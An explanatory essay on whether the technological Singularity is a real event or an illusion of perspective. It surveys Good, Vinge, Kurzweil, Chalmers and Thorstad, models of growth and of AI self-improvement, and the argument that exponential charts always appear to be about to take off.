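# Is the Singularity a Real Event or an Illusion of Perspective?

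## What people mean by the Singularity, and what would make it real

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which technology changes so fast or so deeply that earlier patterns stop holding. In most accounts, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could do the research that leads to better machines, each improvement might bring the next one sooner, and human institutions and forecasts would fall behind.

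Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the Singularity since the 1950s, and they disagree about what it is as well as when it would happen. On the event view, it would be a real change in the world for every observer. On the artefact view, it comes from charts, chosen data and the way people remember the past. On the standpoint view, the change is real but looks singular only to some observers. All three views are hard to assess while the word has no fixed meaning. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and complained that the term sounds mathematical, which leads people to assume infinite growth and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

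### How the word got its meanings

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for the mathematician, who had died the year before. In a passage about what his friend liked to discuss, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, and he paraphrases von Neumann rather than quoting him.

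"Appearance" would suit the artefact and standpoint views rather well, but one word in a paraphrase is weak evidence. Ulam (1957) had sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, warning that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Von Neumann and Ulam both knew the term, but Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant anything so exact.

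In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for what is now called the Singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Much of the paper presents a theory of how the brain holds meaning and memory, because Good believed that a designer would need to understand more about human thought.

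Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word to the mechanism. He used "technological singularity" in a 1983 magazine article and set out the idea fully ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and he thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind.

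The essay also describes the Singularity in terms of knowledge, as a point at which people must discard their old models. Vinge reported that science fiction writers, whose work is to extrapolate, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He allowed that the Singularity might never happen. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. The result would look like a golden age, and it would also be an end of progress.

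The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a much wider public with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period, rather than a moment, in which rapid technological change transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence is a long record of acceleration. He estimates that the rate at which people change their fundamental technical methods doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Yet he states that growth rates stay finite and that there is no mathematical rupture, only the appearance of one "from our currently limited framework". When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book, Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that the metaphor had never referred to infinity, but to a horizon that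 is hard to see past.

Vinge and Kurzweil, who did the most to spread the word "singularity", made little use of its mathematical sense. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), Vinge did not pursue a mathematical singularity, while Kurzweil derived formulas containing one in an appendix to his book but dismissed them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite resources. The two differed on speed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition takes a very short time, from a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose beginning and end people might still argue about. He placed Kurzweil's book in the soft category.

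### Accelerating change, prediction horizon, intelligence explosion

By 2007, popular discussion had mixed these strands together, which annoyed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007), separated them again. In his account, each school has a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

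The core claim of the accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the coming decades will bring more change than past ones did. The strong version of this claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

Yudkowsky's second school, which he calls Event Horizon and associates with Vinge, is about a prediction horizon, the point beyond which a given observer can predict little. The core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. For example, a person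 who could always predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue could play chess as well as Deep Blue.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the school of the intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, where each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, the process would die out after about ten improvements, including the first, while at 1.1 it would grow until something else stopped it.

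Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement of computer chips, to the year 2099, past the arrival of AI that is smarter than people. The horizon school says nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. The forecast also assumes a pace of research that, on the strong explosion claim, would have been exceeded long before then. Evidence for one school can therefore be evidence against another. If the curve continued smoothly through the arrival of superhuman AI, that would vindicate the strong form of accelerating change and count heavily against a sudden explosion.

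Few writers keep to one school. Vinge's founding essay describes both an intelligence explosion and an event horizon, and Sandberg notes that it uses several meanings at once. Sandberg's own, longer list includes some meanings that Yudkowsky leaves out or rejects, among them the "inflexion point", the moment when technology develops fastest, before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky objects that this is a bare definition from which nothing follows. That seems a little harsh, because the definition requires progress to level off after the Singularity. Critics of the other meanings usually offer such levelling off as a refutation.

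Researchers now mostly use "the Singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, and they distinguish several types. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes an explosion that needs only software improvements, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs more chip production as well. Recursive self-improvement is a wider term for AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement may therefore be under way without leading to an intelligence explosion.

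### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

All three schools make claims about the shape of growth, but people often call anything fast "exponential", which hides the important differences. Suppose a quantity x equals 1 today and is growing at 2% a year.

Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant. At 2% a year, the equation is dx/dt = 0.02x, and the solution starting from x = 1 is x = e^(0.02t), with t in years. The quantity doubles about every 35 years and grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 50 years.

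Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the quantity x, so it is 2% a year when x is 1, 4% when x is 2, and 8% when x is 4. This gives the equation dx/dt = 0.02x², whose solution, starting from x = 1, is x = 50/(50 − t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, and the third 6.25. The infinite series of doubling times sums to 50 years, so x exceeds every finite level before year 50. That date is the formula's pole, or finite-time singularity.

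Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. The equation is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), and the term in brackets shrinks towards zero as x approaches K. If K is 10 and r is 2.2%, growth again starts at 2% a year. The curve stays close to the exponential at first, is steepest around year 99, when x reaches half of K, and then flattens out.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
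| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.7 | pole | 2.5 |
| 100 | 7.4 | none | 5.1 |
| 200 | 55 | none | 9.0 |

After ten years the three curves are almost impossible to tell apart, and noisy data would make it impossible, yet one of them leads to a plateau and another to infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the problem would remain even without noise. If growth follows dx/dt = f(x), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting level upwards. That integral is 50 years for 0.02x² and infinite for 0.02x. Because it covers all higher levels, including those nobody has observed yet, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm a pole nor rule one out unless one assumes a formula in advance.

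The date of a pole is just as sensitive to the power chosen. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that raising x to the power 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then solved the equation for any power above 1 and found that every solution has a pole, which comes later the closer the power is to 1. In the example above, the pole comes at year 50 with a power of 2 and at year 500 with a power of 1.1.

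Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a pole. If the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level, the equation is dx/dt = x log x, and x grows as an exponential of an exponential. It eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil preferred this form in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge. But Sandberg points out that Kurzweil's own model of growing knowledge avoids a pole because it assumes that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If more knowledge also brought more computing, the model would have a pole.

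Ord gives a plainer example, in which some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t now in months. That formula has no pole, although many readers of the economic literature would take the growth for a hyperbola.

### Four tests of whether it is real

At least four different facts could make someone say that the Singularity is real.

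Taken literally, a singularity is a point at which some quantity goes to infinity. Hardly anyone defends this version. Sandberg includes infinite progress among his nine meanings of the term but comments that few, if any, find it plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in infinite progress, and he sees a physical obstacle to it, because AI improves in rounds that each take some time, and reaching infinity by a fixed date would require infinitely many rounds.

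A pole in a formula can still be informative. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contain singularities too, as Sandberg notes, and physicists take them as signs of where the theory stops applying. A growth model with a pole may fit well for decades and then point to roughly the time when something outside the model has to take over. There are also harmless infinities. Ord considers the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, that time is infinite, while its percentage of correct answers just arrives at 100. Borrowing from physics, he calls this a coordinate singularity, one that belongs to the way of measuring, as opposed to an essential one, which no change of measure removes. (His "essential" is the physicist's term and does not carry the technical sense that Ulam's phrase has in mathematics.)

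A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress that the earlier trend does not predict. This is a much weaker requirement, since it involves no infinity and no particular curve. If AI made all research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the 2% in the example would become 20%, and the quantity would multiply by 2.7 in five years instead of fifty, but growth would still be exponential. This test is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on the earlier trend. For example, a rising growth rate is a break if the earlier trend was exponential, but not if it was hyperbolic, because hyperbolic growth already includes a rising rate. A dramatic event can also happen without a trend break. Sandberg describes a "linear" singularity, in which machine ability rises by the same amount each year and at some point passes a fixed human level. People who had paid little attention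 to differences among weak machines experience this as a sudden leap.

Others care mainly about whether change outruns institutions' ability to respond. Suppose a legislature needs five years to pass and apply a law. On the hyperbolic curve above, x grows by 11% during the first five years, which is manageable. It doubles between years 40 and 45, and grows sixfold between years 44 and 49. These values are all finite and follow the same formula, but at some point the situation a law was written for has disappeared by the time the law applies. Ord makes the same point with the plain tenfold speed-up. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace, which alone would introduce many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion, because safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding would not speed up to match. A faster legislature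 or a slower laboratory could change the result of this test without any change in what is technically possible.

The last meaning, and the closest to Vinge's opaque wall, is the failure of prediction. This test is incomplete until we specify who is predicting what. Vinge predicted a range of dates and a rapid succession of still more intelligent machines, but he thought we could not predict what life would be like afterwards. Failure of prediction is also weak evidence for anything else, because a true prediction horizon can arise without superhuman intelligence. Sandberg reports a model in which supply and demand repeatedly set the price and quantity of a product. For some settings the model becomes chaotic, so small errors about its present state grow exponentially and forecasts eventually become worthless.

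A person can consistently accept some of these tests and reject others. Kurzweil rejects the infinite quantity. He would have to reject the trend break too, at least for technology as a whole, because his Singularity continues an acceleration he traces back to the origin of life. He does think unenhanced humans will be unable to keep up, but he considers prediction difficult rather than impossible. Vinge expects a break with all earlier progress, a loss of control and a failure of prediction, but his case for them doesn't depend on an infinite quantity.

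Much of the dispute arises because people don't say what would count as a Singularity. Critics commonly object that nothing physical can grow forever and that every growth curve eventually flattens. This rules out only infinite growth, which neither Kurzweil nor Vinge claims will happen. A logistic curve with a ceiling a million times the present level could still break the earlier trend, outpace institutions and defeat forecasters long before it began to flatten. Supporters who document a trend break in AI research, meanwhile, have not shown that governments cannot cope with it, still less that the world beyond it is unknowable.

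## The case for a real event: AI that improves AI

Supporters of the event view rely mainly on Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

An intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but even an endless series ends up only about 21% above the first. An explosion requires that the improvements don't shrink like this, and Good gives no reason in those few lines to think they won't.

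### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
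2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true even if the process were rather slow. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater. If it did, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

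For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. He also points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

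The evidence for this premise is much stronger now. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists recent achievements of AI systems, including proving a result about the equations of fluid flow and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But the report also finds clear weaknesses in continual learning, tasks with very long inputs and robust planning.

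The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is only a closer match to the same brain. Machine learning seems extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which favours the premise.

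An opponent could reply that human intelligence happens to lie near a limit. Genewein and colleagues discuss one version of this, which they call the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. For example, Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, individual systems might level off near the human level, though large groups of them might still go much further.

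Good's argument had a gap at the third premise, which Chalmers fills with his proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Forty-nine such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. The thesis only has to hold for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

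Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He mentions that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and one favourable case from the start of a field is very weak evidence about its later stages.

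The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates it without referring to intelligence. The new version needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability, and a link between it and other abilities people care about, such as doing science. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming and AI research more directly than intelligence.

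### When the loop speeds up

Economic models of the loop replace intelligence with software efficiency, the amount of AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, efficiency has doubled. The key parameter is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

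Let S be the efficiency of the software and E the cumulative research effort, with both equal to 1 at the start. Then S = E^r. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each month is proportional to S. This gives dE/dt = aS, where a is a constant.

To double S, the researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings speed up. If r is 1, they all take the same time, and if r is below 1, they slow down.

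Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.5 months | 12 months | 174 months |
| All ten together | 4.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in every column. When r is 1.5, the infinite series of doubling times adds up to about 58 months, so the formula has a pole at that point. In the notation of the growth equations above, dS/dt is proportional to S^(2 − 1/r). The power is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1, and Moravec found a pole in the equations with a power greater than 1.

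A smooth trend before automation is weak evidence about which column applies. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, if research inputs grow exponentially, software improves exponentially at r times their growth rate. So while companies steadily hire more people, software will improve exponentially whether r is 0.7 or 1.5. The difference appears only when the software starts doing the research itself.

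The model simplifies by assuming that r stays the same however far the software improves, and that researchers need only time to think. Another Forethought model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, adds computing power for experiments as a second input and keeps it constant while the number of AI researchers grows. Judging whether the condition holds in practice requires estimates of r and of how much the need for experiments slows progress.

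### What physical limits remove

No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits on computing, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the maximum information a finite space can hold. They expect practical obstacles to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve well before it gets near infinity.

A ceiling can leave most of the acceleration in place, though. If r is 1.5 and software can become at most about a million times as efficient, which is twenty doublings, the formula puts the twentieth doubling only about two and a half weeks before the pole. The ceiling rules out the infinity, but the twenty doublings still take under five years, compared with twenty years at one doubling a year. Real growth would slow before reaching the ceiling, so more of the acceleration would be lost, but there would still be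 a clear break in the trend.

A low ceiling would make much more difference. If software could improve only eightfold, the three doublings would take 29 months instead of 36, and few people would notice. The important question is therefore how much software can improve, which we can't usefully estimate from the laws of physics. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits. Forethought estimates that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after AI takes over the research, but says the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

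It's also hard to know what a million-fold improvement would mean in practice. The same Forethought analysis cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million times as much effective computing power might be enough to run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts would become 30 million superhuman ones.

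### Many fast copies

AI could also cause a trend break without improving itself. Once a human-level system exists, its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned, run the copies in parallel and speed them up with better hardware. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of such copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to superintelligence, even if each were no smarter than a person.

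Their numbers come from recent trends. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold. After ten years at that rate, the world could run ten billion AI copies for every one it can run today. If spending stopped growing, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall by about three-quarters a year. Work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

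By their standard, a superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A large and fast enough population of human-level systems might meet that standard for problems that divide well into parts. It would help less with problems where each step depends on the last, or where researchers must wait for a physical experiment.

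Copies of an AI may also contribute less than the same number of different researchers. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a critic argued that every human researcher brings new ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can learn different things and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people soon runs out of the best ones. He therefore expects research effort to grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The critic accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, and science depends on disagreement between different people. Nobody has tested either view by running a research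 field with a million copies. Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether groups of near-identical models can gain much from working together.

When r is below 1, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an explosion, but copies can still cause a large burst of progress. If automation makes the research effort ten times larger at the start of the earlier example, where r is 0.7, the first doubling takes 1.2 months. Each doubling still takes about 35% longer than the one before, but the first eight each take less than a year, and together they make the software 256 times as efficient in under three years. At one doubling a year, that would take eight years.

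### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence. But he gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. The sustained growth that the singularity hypothesis predicts would be extraordinary, so the claim starts with a low probability and needs a lot of strong evidence. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and one well-known model had the population reaching infinity in 2026, but growth slowed instead. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond in *Rebooting the singularity* by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis*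 similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. This is a good reply for anyone deciding how to prepare, but it also abandons some of the claims Thorstad was attacking.

Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He argues that using AI researchers would not help, because the problems themselves are harder, whoever works on them.

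He is right about the difficulty, but the feedback model already includes it. When r is 1.5, the tenth doubling takes 64 times as much research as the first but an eighth of the time, because there are 512 times as many researchers. Difficulty prevents an explosion only if it grows faster than the supply of research, which happens when r is below 1. Genewein and colleagues argue that training more human researchers takes years, but a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers within hours if it moved computing power from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new machines. They add that this helps only with the thinking, since the AI researchers would still have to run experiments.

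The third objection is that slow steps, such as experiments, become bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Thorstad expects some part of AI research to be hard to speed up, such as a slow algorithm, a chip factory or a power supply. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so these parts could keep getting faster too. In the economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. That condition matters because a single task that stayed slow would eventually limit the speed of the whole process. But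 even if research stopped accelerating at ten times its former speed, that would be a break from the past trend.

Fourth, Thorstad points to physical constraints. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they use too much energy, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware can keep improving at its old pace, but they are weaker objections to a loop that runs on software alone. Eth and Davidson argue that AI might become dramatically more capable through better software on existing chips, which is why the derivation above keeps hardware fixed. The software loop also has a limit, but nobody knows where it is.

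The last of the five objections is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites research showing that as the computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction grew exponentially, performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

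This objection is strong against anyone who treats faster chips as proof of rising intelligence. It is weaker against the feedback model, which involves no claim about intelligence. The result also depends on the scale, as Chalmers warned. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. But another form of the objection does apply to the feedback model. If ten times as much computing power produced ten times as many AI researchers but only slightly more good ideas, research effort would not be proportional to S, and the condition for an explosion would be harder to meet than r above 1.

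Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of making progress. In one of Bostrom's examples, effort rises with the machine's intelligence while difficulty falls in proportion to it. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. This hyperbolic growth assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's Law, but as Thorstad points out, companies kept Moore's Law going only by greatly increasing their research effort. The feedback model makes a weaker assumption, since it allows each doubling to take more research than the one before.

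### Premises that remain unproved

None of these replies shows that an explosion will happen. The argument still depends on the proportionality thesis or its economic equivalent, an r above 1. That r would have to stay above 1 for many doublings, which a measurement from the first few could not guarantee. Nor has anyone proved that a million copies would do roughly the work of a million researchers.

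A system that improves itself also needs a way to test whether each new version is better, and AI might run out of such tests. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and they say that nobody has yet found tests of general ability that work well above the human level and can keep up with rapid improvement. Without them, self-improvement might stall or make the systems worse. The problem would be smaller in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many answers. Some abilities could therefore explode while others improve much more slowly, and Chalmers accepts that it is an open question how closely different abilities would rise together.

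Chalmers considers deliberate choices the most likely obstacle. People might decide against building such systems, or advanced AI might have reasons not to create its successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to stop their development, because another country might then get there first.

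## The case that it is an artefact of charts and memory

Supporters of the artefact view argue that people would see a Singularity just ahead even if nothing unusual were coming, because of the way they draw curves and remember the past. If that is right, the impression that progress is about to go vertical is not evidence either way, and an intelligence explosion could still be possible.

The best-known version comes from the writer Kevin Kelly, whose criticism Kurzweil answered in 2006. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly (2006) argued that anyone who looks back along an exponential curve will find a singularity at the end of it, whatever the date. He reposted the essay in 2026 with a note calling the Singularity "an ongoing illusion". Kelly does not deny that computers are changing the world, and he expects a real shift to a new level of organisation, though he doubts that people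 could notice it from within.

### Why an exponential always seems about to take off

Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and a chart of it from 1850 to 1950 is scaled so that the 1950 value reaches the top. The curve is at half height in 1940, a quarter in 1930 and about 3% in 1900. It looks almost flat for decades and then shoots up. Most people would conclude from the chart that something dramatic was starting around 1950.

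If the same quantity is charted from 1900 to 2000, the vertical axis must cover a range 32 times as large, because the quantity has grown 32-fold since 1950. The curve is at half its final height in 1990, a quarter in 1980 and about 3% in 1950. Apart from the numbers on the axes, the two charts are identical, and the year in which the first curve seemed to explode is now on the flat part of the second.

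If x = e^(gt), then moving s years along the curve gives e^(g(t+s)) = e^(gs) × e^(gt), which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Scaling each chart to its last value removes that constant. The height u years before the end of the chart is then e^(−gu) times the maximum, whatever the end date, so nobody can tell from the shape alone where on an exponential they are.

Philip Winston drew the effect as a series of charts, which Kelly added to the essay. In the first, the curve goes vertical in 30 years' time. When Winston extends the chart by ten years, the stretch that had looked vertical flattens and a new vertical stretch appears at the right edge. Further extensions do the same. His last chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, so the exponential is a straight line and no point on it stands out.

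This counts against Kurzweil's (2005) claim, in *The Singularity Is Near*, that technological change was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The physicist Theodore Modis, who reviewed the book for a forecasting journal, showed in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the knee's position depends on the graph's vertical scale. He plotted one exponential on four different scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. An exponential grows by the same percentage throughout, so it has no inherent knee, and where one appears depends on what the observer counts as high.

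Exponential growth is also too common to be a sign of a coming singularity. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave the example of a bank account that pays 1% a year. The balance grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, but the owner never experiences a wealth explosion. A literal singularity would require doubling times to shrink to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that.

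The choice of what to plot also matters. In a second CITP post, from January 2018, Felten pointed out that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold in several decades without fundamentally changing human existence, because the things people care about respond only weakly to it. He found it plausible that the design of new machines responds weakly too. If intelligence I grew at a rate proportional to log I, it would grow roughly as T log T over a time T, barely faster than a straight line. But that weak response is an assumption about returns to research, which redrawing the chart cannot settle. Felten also made his remark about human existence before the same growth in computing had produced today's AI systems.

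### The Countdown to Singularity

Kurzweil's most famous chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots the main events of biological and technological evolution on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis gives the number of years since each event, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that event to the next. The points lie close to a straight line, from the origin of life, two billion years before the first complex cells, to the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web. Because the chart shows the intervals between events rather than an exponentially growing quantity, the rescaling argument doesn't apply to it directly.

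The line means that each milestone came roughly halfway between the previous one and the present. The gap to the next event is about half the event's age both for the origin of life, nearly four billion years ago, and for the personal computer, which appeared about thirty years before the book.

Kevin Drum, a blogger at *Washington Monthly*, agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis but thought this chart was a cheat because it stopped about thirty years before the present. In a post titled *The Singularity*, Drum (2005) extended the line to the previous month, which implied that inventions as important as agriculture or the computer should have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why, in that case, the Singularity was still forty years away.

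Extending the line gives an absurd result because the axis measures time back from the present. If every gap is half the age of the event before it, an event from two weeks ago is followed by another one week later, and an event from yesterday by another twelve hours later. The gaps shrink to zero on whatever day someone draws the chart.

Kelly concluded that the chart would have shown the Singularity as imminent at almost any time in history. If it had been drawn in 1800, it would have put the Singularity in 1800. Kelly thought the same was true at the invention of radio and at the appearance of the first cities.

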